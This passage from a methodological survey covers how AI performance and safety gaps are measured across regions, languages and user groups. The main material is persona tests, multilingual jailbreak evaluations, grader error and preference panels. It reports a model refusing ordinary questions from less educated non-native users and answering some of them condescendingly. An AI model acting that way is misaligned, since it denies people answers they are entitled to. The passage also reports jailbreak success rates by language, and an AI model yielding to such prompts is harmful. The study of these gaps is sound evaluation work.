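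After the update, North's mix is 90/10 and South's is 40/60, and the formula gives a shared mix of about 76/24. Suppose South's score in other languages were 64% instead of 74%. Its overall score would then be 75.2%, against 90.2% for North. Of the 15-point gap, about 2.5 points come from moving North to the shared mix, 2.4 from South's lower scores (the concept shift), and 10.2 from moving to South's own mix. The concept shift is small because other languages make up only 24% of the shared mix, although they supply most of South's requests. Closing the 10-point difference in other languages would raise the overall score for South's own users by 6 points. An evaluator should report the shared mix alongside the split so that readers do not mistake the concept shift for the harm to users in the region.

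Cai and colleagues checked the method on cases where they knew the cause. In the West Virginia and Maryland example, they deliberately left education out of the data, and the method attributed much of the drop to concept shift. Recording education turned that concept shift into a difference in mix. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

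Two further tests varied the ages of the people in the training data. In one, a model trained only on people up to 25 predicted correctly for 66% of the general population. The method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to the last step, which covers people missing from the training data, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the other, young people were overrepresented but older people were included. The method attributed more of the loss to the first step, and reweighting the existing training data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

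That last remedy changes the model, whereas the weights elsewhere in this section change only the evaluation of a finished model. Weighting the training data can move errors from one group to another. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a widely used scheme that weights training cases to make groups and outcomes independent. For a minority group in which the outcome was more common, the share of cases the models missed rose by 6 percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

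*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) offers an alternative to Cai's method. It also gives confidence intervals for the parts and does not require detailed causal knowledge. It assumes that the two populations cover the same kinds of cases, so it fails in the Tamil example unless the evaluator first restricts the comparison to requests that occur in both. For text, the paper suggests replacing the raw input with compact numerical summaries or interpretable concepts drawn from it. The split would then depend on how much information those summaries or concepts retain.

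### Which kind of shift dominates

Reweighting would be a safe default if most regional gaps came from mix, but concept shift dominated in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), which introduced a test collection called WhyShift. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models on census and traffic tables from one place and tested them in another, with one comparison across years. They then applied Cai's method to 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of the pairs according to the paper's introduction, and accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of them according to a later passage. With either figure, reweighting alone could not have predicted most of these drops.

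Concept shift's share of the performance drop varied widely between cases. For income prediction, it accounted for 89% of a 10.3-point fall between California and Puerto Rico. For taxi data from New York and Bogotá, it accounted for all of a 16.1-point fall. But predictions of public health insurance fell 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of that. Reweighting may therefore be safer between dates in one region than between regions, although the evidence for this includes only one comparison over time. Liu and colleagues may also have overrepresented concept shift by counting only large drops, since modest changes in the population mix seldom lower a model's performance by 8 points.

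Later work has mostly built on this finding rather than tested it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 pairs of places in census data, but it assumes that concept shift is common and looks for ways to adapt models to it. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a retitled version of the WhyShift study, reports that algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. The census results of Pfohl and colleagues provide some newer evidence, but they point in different directions for two outcomes within one state.

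Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for chatbots. Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be rarer in language tasks, because a text usually contains most of the information needed to label it, whereas a census table omits much that affects a person's income. That argument gives some support to weighting by the full text of each request, but much less to weighting by language and age alone, which omit nearly everything that makes a request easy or hard.

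## Controlled tests across regions, languages and user groups

In a controlled test, an evaluator sends the same requests to one fixed version of a system several times and changes only the language or the description of the user. Every condition has the same mix of requests, so any gap between scores must be a difference within strata. If the evaluator instead takes each group's own requests from traffic logs, the gap also includes differences in the mix. In practice, something else often changes too, such as the accuracy of the grader, the quality of the translation or the data behind the model.

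### The same questions from different users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short biography of the user in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, which contains science exam questions. They ran each test four times on three language models from the first half of 2024 and compared the results with a control that had no biography. The score is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, so a refusal counts as a failure.

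The questions stay the same, so this design isolates differences within strata. In one part of the study, the two biographies for each country differ only in the user's education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
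| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's score on the science questions fell by 26 points for the less educated user from Iran, while GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3 did much worse on the science questions with any of these biographies, but slightly better on the questions about misconceptions. A finding about one model and one kind of question may therefore not hold for others.

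A second set of biographies described a man and a woman from each of three countries. Claude's average science score was 95.1% for highly educated Americans and 92.1% for highly educated Iranians, a gap of 3 points. For less educated users, the gap was 12 points. A regional comparison would therefore depend on what share of each country's users are highly educated, even if everyone asked the same questions. An evaluator who recorded only the country would see a concept shift whenever that share changed.

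All three models also scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA when the biography described a non-native English speaker. On SciQ, Claude and Llama 3 showed a similar but statistically weaker drop. Scores were generally lowest for users who were both non-native speakers and less educated.

Refusals explain part of Claude's drop in accuracy. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control and 3.0% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 refused fewer than 0.2% of questions in every condition, and Llama 3 fewer than 2%. Claude sometimes refused a question because of the user's stated background, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. The researchers read its refusals to less educated users and marked 43.7% as condescending or mocking.

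The main weakness is that one or two biographies represent each type of user. Llama 3 scored 67.4% on science for the highly educated American in the table, but 89.1% and 90.2% for two other highly educated Americans, whose biographies came from real doctoral students. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, but a 23-point spread within one type suggests that the details of a biography can matter as much as the trait it is meant to show. Their significance tests don't account for this variation. Claude's result is better supported, because its science score fell for all five of the less educated Iranian and Chinese users.

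GPT-4 also wrote most of the biographies of less educated people, and language models tend to caricature the people they imitate. Few users introduce themselves this way, although a chatbot with a memory feature may store similar information. The study is good evidence that a model can treat identical questions differently, but it can't show how large the effect is among a country's actual users.

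### The same prompts in several languages

A network of government AI safety institutes has run the most extensive official tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. It found no published record of a later exercise.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the language part of the second exercise, which tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The paper does not identify which results belong to which model. Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 are *jailbreaks*, written to trick the model into ignoring its rules. The rest concern privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Speakers of each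 language marked the replies as acceptable or unacceptable.

On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Scores were lowest on jailbreaks, especially outside English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

The institutes wrote separate accounts of their languages, so the level of detail varies. The last column shows how often the *judge*, a third language model that graded the replies, disagreed with the human annotators.

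| Language | Main finding | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | In Japan's own run, jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% of the time against 26.3% in English for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Some harmful detail after a warning; more invented or meaningless text | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | Some harmful detail after a warning | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 21 replies acceptable in English but not in Farsi, out of 496 | 8.9% |
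| French | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks | 8.3% |
| Korean | About 50% acceptable on jailbreaks for at least one model | 6.7% |
| Kiswahili | About 50% acceptable on jailbreaks for at least one model; models up to 31 points apart within a category | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | No more likely to be unacceptable than English | 5% or less |
| Malay | Some harmful detail after a warning | 5% or less |

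Comparing these languages directly would bring back a mix effect, because the Cantonese and Farsi tests contained no jailbreaks. Suppose a model gives acceptable replies to 50% of jailbreaks and 95% of other prompts in every language. It would score 79% on the full set and 95% in a language tested without jailbreaks. Vij and colleagues say that their headline figures may exclude languages with partial translations, which would avoid this problem.

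The third exercise moved from chat to agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and file search. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The larger model handled between 33% and 57% of tasks safely, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. English scored slightly higher overall, at about 40%, but only because of the larger model.

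Chance explains some of that spread. If the larger model's true pass rate were 46% in every language, nine independent samples of 156 tasks would typically span about 12 points. The actual range was 24 points. Using the same tasks in each language reduces the noise, but each agent ran only once per language, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of real differences. Seah and colleagues advise against drawing firm quantitative conclusions from so few tasks.

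### Graders that err more in some languages

A grader's errors can create a regional gap or hide one. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful replies in a language, $d$ the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The grader then reports a harmful share of

$$\tilde h = d\,h + f\,(1-h).$$

Suppose 10% of replies are harmful in both North and South. A grader that catches 90% of harmful replies in North's language but only 50% in South's, with no false alarms, will flag 9% of replies in North and 5% in South. South looks safer only because the grader misses more harmful replies there. If the grader instead catches 90% in both languages but wrongly flags 8% of harmless replies in South's, it will flag 16.2% of replies in South, which will then look much less safe than North.

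The Japanese institute's data allow this calculation for a real grader. The institute had people check the grader's verdicts on 400 replies from each model, none of them from the jailbreak tests.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies, according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable replies, according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 (38.0%) | 224 (56.0%) |
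| Refusals, according to the judge | 67 (16.8%) | 150 (37.5%) |

The judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable replies and almost two thirds of the second's. It never labelled an acceptable reply unacceptable, so all its errors made the models look safer than they were. Across languages, the usual miss was a reply that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content.

An evaluator who knows $d$ and $f$ can correct the reported figure:

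$$h = \frac{\tilde h - f}{d - f}.$$

For the first Japanese model, $f = 0$ and $d = 41/81$, so the formula converts 10.3% back to 20.3%. But using the same $d$ for the second model would give 5.4% instead of the 7.5% that people found. The second model had only 30 unacceptable replies, so the difference in $d$ between the models may be due to chance. It is still safer for people to check a random sample of replies for each model in each language.

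The refusal figures are also 19 to 21 points too low. Vij and colleagues report that refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tend to be indirect, because a blunt refusal would seem impolite. The Farsi annotator found that the judge recognised a refusal only if it came at the start of the reply. But in Kiswahili, the judge counted significantly more refusals than people did. A company that used this judge to compare refusal rates between Japan and Kenya could find a large gap that did not exist.

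Disagreement rates alone don't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. If a judge wrongly passes as many replies as it wrongly fails, the overall score stays the same. In the agent tests, two newly chosen judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so automatic grading alone would have put Mandarin at a disadvantage.

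*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows how much can rest on the grader. It tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages, using machine translation and a small model as the only grader. The grader marked none of the English replies as unsafe, but 35 of the 375 others:

- 5 of 75 in Tagalog
- 8 of 75 in Swahili
- 8 of 75 in Bengali
- 14 of 150 in Hindi and Yoruba combined

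The consistent direction suggests a real safety gap, but grading errors could also explain it. If the model were equally safe in all six languages, a grader that wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless replies outside English would produce the same result. The note cites research that found English-centred safety filters much less accurate on prompts localised to African languages.

Human graders vary too. A French and an English annotator disagreed about whether similar advice on defeating copyright protection was detailed enough to help anyone. In the second exercise, annotators could see the judge's verdict and which model had replied. This may have pulled their marks towards the judge's. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

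### Translation faults

Translating a prompt may change the request. The Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin, and the team had to edit the output heavily. Its Farsi prompts used formal language, although people may chat with an AI system informally. English names in Farsi sentences also mixed two scripts that run in opposite directions, a difficulty that prompts originally written in Farsi might not have.

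In a chat test, poor ability in a language can raise a model's safety score in that language, because a model that misunderstands a prompt may appear to behave safely. The French team describes a prompt that told a model to avoid discussing space travel and then asked it to decode a question about the Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, so it appeared to follow the rule. A better model might have decoded the question correctly and broken the rule.

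The agent tests can have the opposite bias, because an agent could fail a harmless task when it couldn't get a tool to work. Translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool, which broke the tool. In a regional table, these failures would look like unsafe behaviour. Translation accounts for only some of them, since about 30% of harmless tasks ended in some failure of execution even in English.

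Models also replied in the wrong language. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin. In one Japanese test, 62% of some models' replies were in English. A grader may call such a reply safe, but it is useless to someone who reads only Japanese. Evaluators should therefore report, alongside the safety score, how often models reply in the user's language.

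Local law can also change the right answer. The Cantonese team judged replies from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there, so a prompt meant to test copyright violation was harmless.

Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies, and the rest to annotators' judgement. This is some reassurance about the human graders, but a badly translated prompt also changes the reply, so the 80% includes differences caused by translation. One way to separate these from other differences between languages is to have native speakers write some prompts from scratch and check whether the gap stays the same.

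### Models trained on another group's prompts

Real groups of users send different prompts. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) tried to measure these differences and their effects on model performance. They used the English conversations in WildChat, a collection from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They sorted the conversations in three ways: into 12 successive periods, into eight groups by when a person first appeared and how heavily they used the service, and into nine places, including California, Moscow and Tokyo.

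Each of their comparisons uses two copies of the same base model. One copy, the home model, is trained on prompts and replies from the target set. The other, the outside model, is trained on a different set, such as one from an earlier period or another place. Both then answer the same 100 new prompts from the target set, and GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie. The researchers tested 192 pairings with each of three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

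| Sets differ by | Pairings | Similarity of prompts | Outside model loses | Outside model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity measure, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and lower values mean that the prompts differ more. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other.

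The paper's abstract reports a "73% average loss" in performance, meaning that the outside model lost 73% of comparisons on average across all the pairings. This is different from a fall in accuracy, because a model could lose 88% of comparisons by being slightly worse on almost every prompt while still answering most of them well.

The experiment also varies the system. Both models answer the same prompts but were trained differently, so the loss rate measures neither a mix effect nor a difference within strata for a single deployed system. Measuring those would require one model's scores on each group's prompts, which the loss rates don't provide because the home model changes with each target set. The similarity scores are more useful here because they indicate that the mix of prompts differs by time and place, even among English conversations on one service.

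The similarity scores don't predict the losses well. Prompts from different user groups were more similar than prompts from different periods, yet the outside model's loss rate was twice as high across user groups. The prompts from Tokyo and California had a similarity of 0.54, the same as the average between periods, but the Tokyo model lost 77% of comparisons on Californian prompts.

A design difference described in an appendix could explain much of this. In the comparisons over time, the training sets overlap. When the target is month 5, for example, the home model learns from months 0 to 5, and an outside model might learn from months 0 to 2. About half of the home model's training prompts then come from the outside model's own months, and only a sixth come from month 5. In the comparisons across user groups and places, the home model learns only from the target set. The two kinds of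 comparison are therefore not equivalent, so the results do not show that a change of place harms a model twice as much as the passage of time.

Overlap doesn't explain why the outside models almost never won in the other comparisons. The home model had a huge advantage in nearly every pairing, whereas if one group's data were better for training, its model would also win on other groups' prompts. One possible reason is that the same people appear in both training and testing. Seegmiller and Preum made sure that no test prompt was in the home model's training data, but they don't describe keeping each person's prompts together in one set. Heavy users often sent variations of a single template, and two of the sample prompts from Pennsylvania are requests for scripts about college sport. The home model may have learned the habits of a few individuals rather than something general about a place.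 Assigning each user entirely to training or to testing would show whether this matters.

The loss rates also have no baseline, because the researchers measured how similar randomly divided prompts were but did not report how often models trained on such random sets beat each other.

Other limits make the result hard to apply to large commercial chatbots. Each base model learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 or 10,000 prompts, while developers of general chatbots normally use a much broader collection. Doubling the model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters did not help, but that is a narrow range. GPT-4o was the only judge. Users were identified by IP address, which several people may share and one person may change. Despite the restriction to English, one of the prompts chosen to represent Paris is in French, so language may explain part of the difference between places.

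### Endoscopy images from Nepal

Medical imaging offers an example outside chatbots of models trained in one region and tested on images from patients in another. Oli, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, collected 1,300 endoscopy images (pictures from a camera inside the gut) from 290 patients at a hospital in Nepal. They trained two types of image classifier on each of two Scandinavian collections and tested the classifiers on the Nepali images. The table gives F1, which combines precision with the share of cases found.

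| Training images | Classifier | F1 on its own test images | F1 on the Nepali images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperKvasir (Norway) | ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| HyperKvasir (Norway) | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| GastroVision (Norway and Sweden) | ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| GastroVision (Norway and Sweden) | DenseNet-121 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Oli and colleagues present these falls as the effect of population shift. The classifiers plainly failed on the new images, but the patients were only one of several things that changed:

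- The two European collections use different labels from the Nepali one, so the researchers had to translate between them and drop findings that had no match.
- The hospital had recorded the camera model for only 17% of the images, so nobody can compare results on similar equipment.
- Doctors had saved only the images they thought worth keeping, and specialists then chose among those.
- Three experts who labelled the same 100 images agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.51 and 0.76 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance.

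A change in the mix of findings can lower F1 even if a classifier recognises each finding equally well everywhere. Suppose it catches 90% of ulcers and wrongly flags 10% of other images. Its F1 is 0.90 if half the images show an ulcer, but 0.64 if only one in ten does, because half of its flags are then false. The mix alone can't account for falls as large as those in the table, but because it can lower F1, a lower score in Nepal doesn't necessarily reflect a difference within strata.

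Models trained on the Nepali images also did poorly. Their mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a model ranks images for each finding, was 0.18 for ResNet and 0.30 for DenseNet when every finding counted equally. These scores aren't comparable with F1, but they suggest that the images or labels are difficult even without a change of region. Training first on the Norwegian images and then on the Nepali ones raised both scores to about 0.40, so at least some of what a model learns from Norwegian patients carries over.

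The share of the fall that is due to population is unknown. The Nepali specialists could check the effect of labelling by relabelling a sample of the European test images under their own scheme. If the European classifiers also scored badly on those, different labelling would be one cause of the fall. Testing the classifiers on images from Nepali and European patients taken with the same type of camera would then show how much of the remaining fall is due to equipment.

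The study also asked five recent general-purpose models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, to describe the Nepali images. An automatic measure called GREEN scored these descriptions from 0 to 1 against the experts' descriptions. The best model overall, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.73. Some models reached 0.96 on infection, but the average across all five was only 0.41 for abnormalities and 0.31 for anatomical landmarks. The experts wrote their reference descriptions by correcting drafts from GPT-4o, so the scores may favour models that write like GPT-4o.

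Oli and colleagues call these models comparatively robust, but did not score them on European images. The low scores for abnormalities could reflect something about Nepali patients, or the models could perform poorly on this task everywhere. A regional comparison would need to use the same models, questions and reviewers for images from both places.

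## Recruited panels weighted to a population

Controlled tests can show that a system treats two kinds of user differently, but not how common each kind is in a region or what those people would ask. A recruited panel helps with both. The investigator chooses whom to invite, records each participant's age, country and other traits, and lets participants write their own requests. The investigator can then use the recorded traits to weight the panel to match a stated population.

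### HUMAINE's paired conversations

HUMAINE is a chatbot ranking built on such a panel. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). All three work for Prolific, the company through which they recruited the participants.

Each participant picked a topic and typed messages into a single box, which sent them to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges (the median was six), the participant chose the better model or declared a tie on five questions. One asked for an overall verdict, and the others covered task performance, communication style, the flow of the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. A language model checked messages for carelessness, and participants who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample, had to leave the study.

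Recruitment filled 22 strata. Each country had three age bands and four ethnic groups, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Unlike the strata in earlier sections, these overlap. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belongs to three. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Keeping the strata at similar sizes gives small groups enough data, but the raw totals don't represent any real population, so the ranking needs weights.

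### From votes to scores

The usual way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each competitor a skill value and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two values. Petrova and colleagues use a version called Bradley-Terry-Davidson, which allows for ties, and add adjustments for the participant's traits. When a participant compares models $a$ and $b$, the advantage of $a$ is

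$$\eta = (\theta_a - \theta_b) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(u_a - u_b), \qquad u_a = u_a^{\text{age}} + u_a^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_a^{\text{politics}}.$$

Here $\theta_a$ is the model's baseline skill. Each $u$ term raises or lowers that skill for people in the participant's age, ethnic or political group. The adjustments for each trait average zero across its groups, and the factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the three together on about the same scale as one. The chances of the three possible votes are then

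$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(b \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu.$$

A larger $\nu$ means more ties. Each of the five questions has its own skills, adjustments and $\nu$.

Suppose two models, $a$ and $b$, have the same baseline skill, but $a$ has an adjustment of +0.15 among people aged 18 to 34 and −0.15 among people over 55, while $b$ has the reverse. For a younger participant, $\eta = 0.30/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.17$. With $\nu = 0.22$, which produces about 10% ties, $a$ wins 53% of the time and $b$ wins 37%. Among older participants, $b$ wins 53% and $a$ wins 37%.

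The model is *hierarchical*, meaning that it estimates the group adjustments together, along with how widely they vary. For each trait, a scale value $\tau$ multiplies all the adjustments. The prior treats $\tau$ as probably small, with a mean of 1/12, so the estimated differences between groups are large only if the votes support them. The estimate for a group with few votes stays closer to the average. This is a form of partial pooling, and a later section gives a formula for it.

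Plain post-stratification would not work here. The three traits form 36 combinations in the US and 60 in the UK, and the median combination has only 105 comparisons. Since 28 models make 378 possible pairs, most pairs never met within a given combination. The hierarchical model fills these gaps by assuming that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. After fitting it, the researchers weight the adjustments by each group's share of the population, $w_g$:

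$$\theta_a^{\text{pop}} = \theta_a + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_{\text{traits}} \sum_{g} w_g\, u_{a,g}.$$

Survey researchers call this combination *multilevel regression and post-stratification*. Because the effects are added together, the formula needs only the separate totals for each trait, as raking does. Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political shares must come from another source.

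A model's final score is its expected number of points from one match against each of the other 27 models, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

The assumption that effects add up would be wrong if, for example, age mattered more among supporters of one party than another. The researchers checked this by comparing the tie rate in each pair of groups with the rate that the separate effects would predict.

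| Traits combined | Variation not explained by separate effects, US | Largest gap, US | Variation not explained by separate effects, UK | Largest gap, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and politics | 7% | 0.9 points | 35% | 3.6 points |
| Age and ethnicity | 41% | 2.0 points | 29% | 2.3 points |
| Politics and ethnicity | 41% | 1.9 points | 50% | 8.5 points |

Most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, even though the percentages look large. The smallest UK group, Black supporters of Reform UK, has 26 observations, so a tie rate of 10% in that group would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The check also measures only how often people declare a tie. Two groups could tie equally often and prefer different models, so the check provides little evidence about whether the effects on the ranking are additive.

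### What changed with age and country

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek V3 was second. Many lower-ranked models had scores too close to distinguish statistically.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some of this movement is chance, because models with nearly equal scores will swap places in any subsample, and Petrova and colleagues give no figure for randomly formed groups. But chance also affects the political and ethnic groups, and ranks in those groups moved only about half as far, so age probably has a real effect.

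Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, shows the largest differences that the researchers describe.

| Rank of Magistral Medium | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th |
| United Kingdom | 2nd | 10th |

The model's rank differs between the two countries by one place among younger people and five among older people. It differs between the age groups by four places in the US and eight in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries. These are only two of the 28 models, and where scores are close, a tiny difference may move a model a few places. The paper gives no average shift between countries to compare with the 2.8 for age, and its formula has no separate term for country. It is good evidence that a national ranking depends on the ages of the people who vote, but weak evidence on how much country matters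 among people of the same age.

The age gap also may not reflect a difference in taste. Both models in a pair received the same messages, but each participant chose the topic. If older people asked more about health and younger people more about programming, the mix of tasks could explain part of the gap. The researchers later used a language model to sort the conversations (71.5% were requests for information, and 12.9% concerned health), so they could check whether the gap remains within a topic.

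The panel's requests may also differ from those of ordinary users. Participants were paid £9 an hour to hold a conversation, and some may have had nothing in particular to ask. Weighting the panel to the census corrects for differences in the recorded traits, but not for differences in what people ask.

### Preference and safety

HUMAINE measures which reply people prefer, and the preferred reply may not be correct or safe. Petrova and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with the panel but 13th on HELM, a set of technical tests.

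On trust, ethics and safety, participants declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall verdict. These ties don't show that both models are safe, because most people chose everyday topics that offered little opportunity for harm, and participants may not recognise a harmful reply. So many ties also leave little information for ranking the models. An advantage of $\eta = 0.3$ earns a model about 63% of the available points when 10% of votes are ties, but only about 55% when 65% are. Petrova and colleagues conclude that judging safety requires conversations designed to raise it. A regional panel could do this by giving every participant the same sensitive requests and having trained graders mark the replies.

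Ties in the overall verdict also rose with age, from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. A country with older participants would therefore show smaller gaps between models, even if its participants had the same preferences when they picked a winner.

The panel also covers only two countries, both rich and mainly English-speaking. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, although participants' age may well still matter for newer models. The weights cover age, ethnicity and politics, but not education, income or familiarity with AI. They also don't correct for any differences between people who sign up for paid online studies and others of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

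### The census or the current users

HUMAINE's ranking estimates how all adults in the two countries would choose, including those who never use a chatbot. A developer may care more about its current users, whose mix of ages can be quite different.

The choice of target population can change which model ranks first, even when the votes are the same. In the earlier invented example, younger people prefer the first model and older people prefer the second. The second model has the higher weighted skill in a population where 28% of adults are aged 18 to 34 and 40% are over 55, but the first has the higher weighted skill among users of whom 45% are 18 to 34 and 20% are over 55.

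*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) compares the two targets on real data. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults in June 2026, also through Prolific. All had used an AI assistant in the past month.

No census counts AI users, so Zou had to construct the target. Zou multiplied the number of adults in each combination of age and education by the estimated share who use AI, from Pew Research Center surveys. Suppose 40% of adults are under 35, and 60% of them use AI compared with 30% of older adults. Then 24 of every 100 adults are younger users and 18 are older users, so people under 35 make up 57% of users. Pew reports adoption by age and by education but not by the two together, so Zou used raking to fit the combinations.

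The table shows how four results changed with the weights. The last column is the average distance from the default weights, in percentage points.

| Weights | Effective sample size | ChatGPT is main assistant | Gemini is main assistant | Claude is main assistant | Concerned about data use | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,999 | 59.6% | 24.6% | 7.0% | 80.3% | 0.6 |
| AI users, by age and education (default) | about 1,800 | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | 80.4% | – |
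| The same, plus industry | about 1,320 | 58.0% | 25.2% | 6.4% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| The same, plus inferred income and employment | about 890 | 55.5% | 27.3% | 7.8% | 79.5% | 1.6 |
| General adult population | about 620 | 52.0% | 30.5% | 6.2% | 78.3% | 3.6 |

Weighting to the general population instead of AI users moved the results by 3.6 points on average, more than twice as much as any change of technique that kept AI users as the target. ChatGPT's lead over Gemini fell from 33 points to about 22. Age probably explains much of this drop. People who mainly used Gemini were 42 on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT, and weighting to all adults gives older respondents more influence.

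Nearly all the movement in the average came from the shares of ChatGPT and Gemini. Concern about data use fell by 2.1 points with the general-population weights, but it fell by the same amount when Zou only added industry to the default weights. Zou also doesn't list the traits behind the general-population weights. If they included more than age and education, some of the 3.6 points would be due to technique after all. The survey asked about habits and attitudes, so we can't tell from it how far a safety or accuracy score would move. An evaluator can find that out with little extra work by computing the score with both targets.

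Zou calls the general population the wrong target for this survey because every respondent uses AI. Non-users are an empty stratum, like Tamil in the earlier example. HUMAINE has less of this problem. It recruited people by demographic group and had them talk to the models during the study, so its participants could include people who rarely use AI.

If a panel covers non-users, a government that plans to offer a chatbot to every citizen can reasonably weight the panel to the census. The census also changes slowly, which makes it a good fixed standard for comparing one year with the next. Current users are the right target for a claim about how well a system serves people today, but that target needs frequent updating as new groups take up AI.

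### Voters who select themselves

The best-known rankings of chatbots by human preference come from open websites rather than panels. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, anyone can enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote. Arena had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), far more than anyone could afford to collect from a panel. But nobody selected the voters, and the published data contain almost nothing about them.

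Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, analysed Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that the language of the prompt was the only available clue to which group a voter belonged to. They kept the four most common languages and 23 models, which left 37,109 votes:

- English: 26,172 (71%)
- Polish: 4,842 (13%)
- Russian: 3,530 (10%)
- Chinese: 2,565 (7%)

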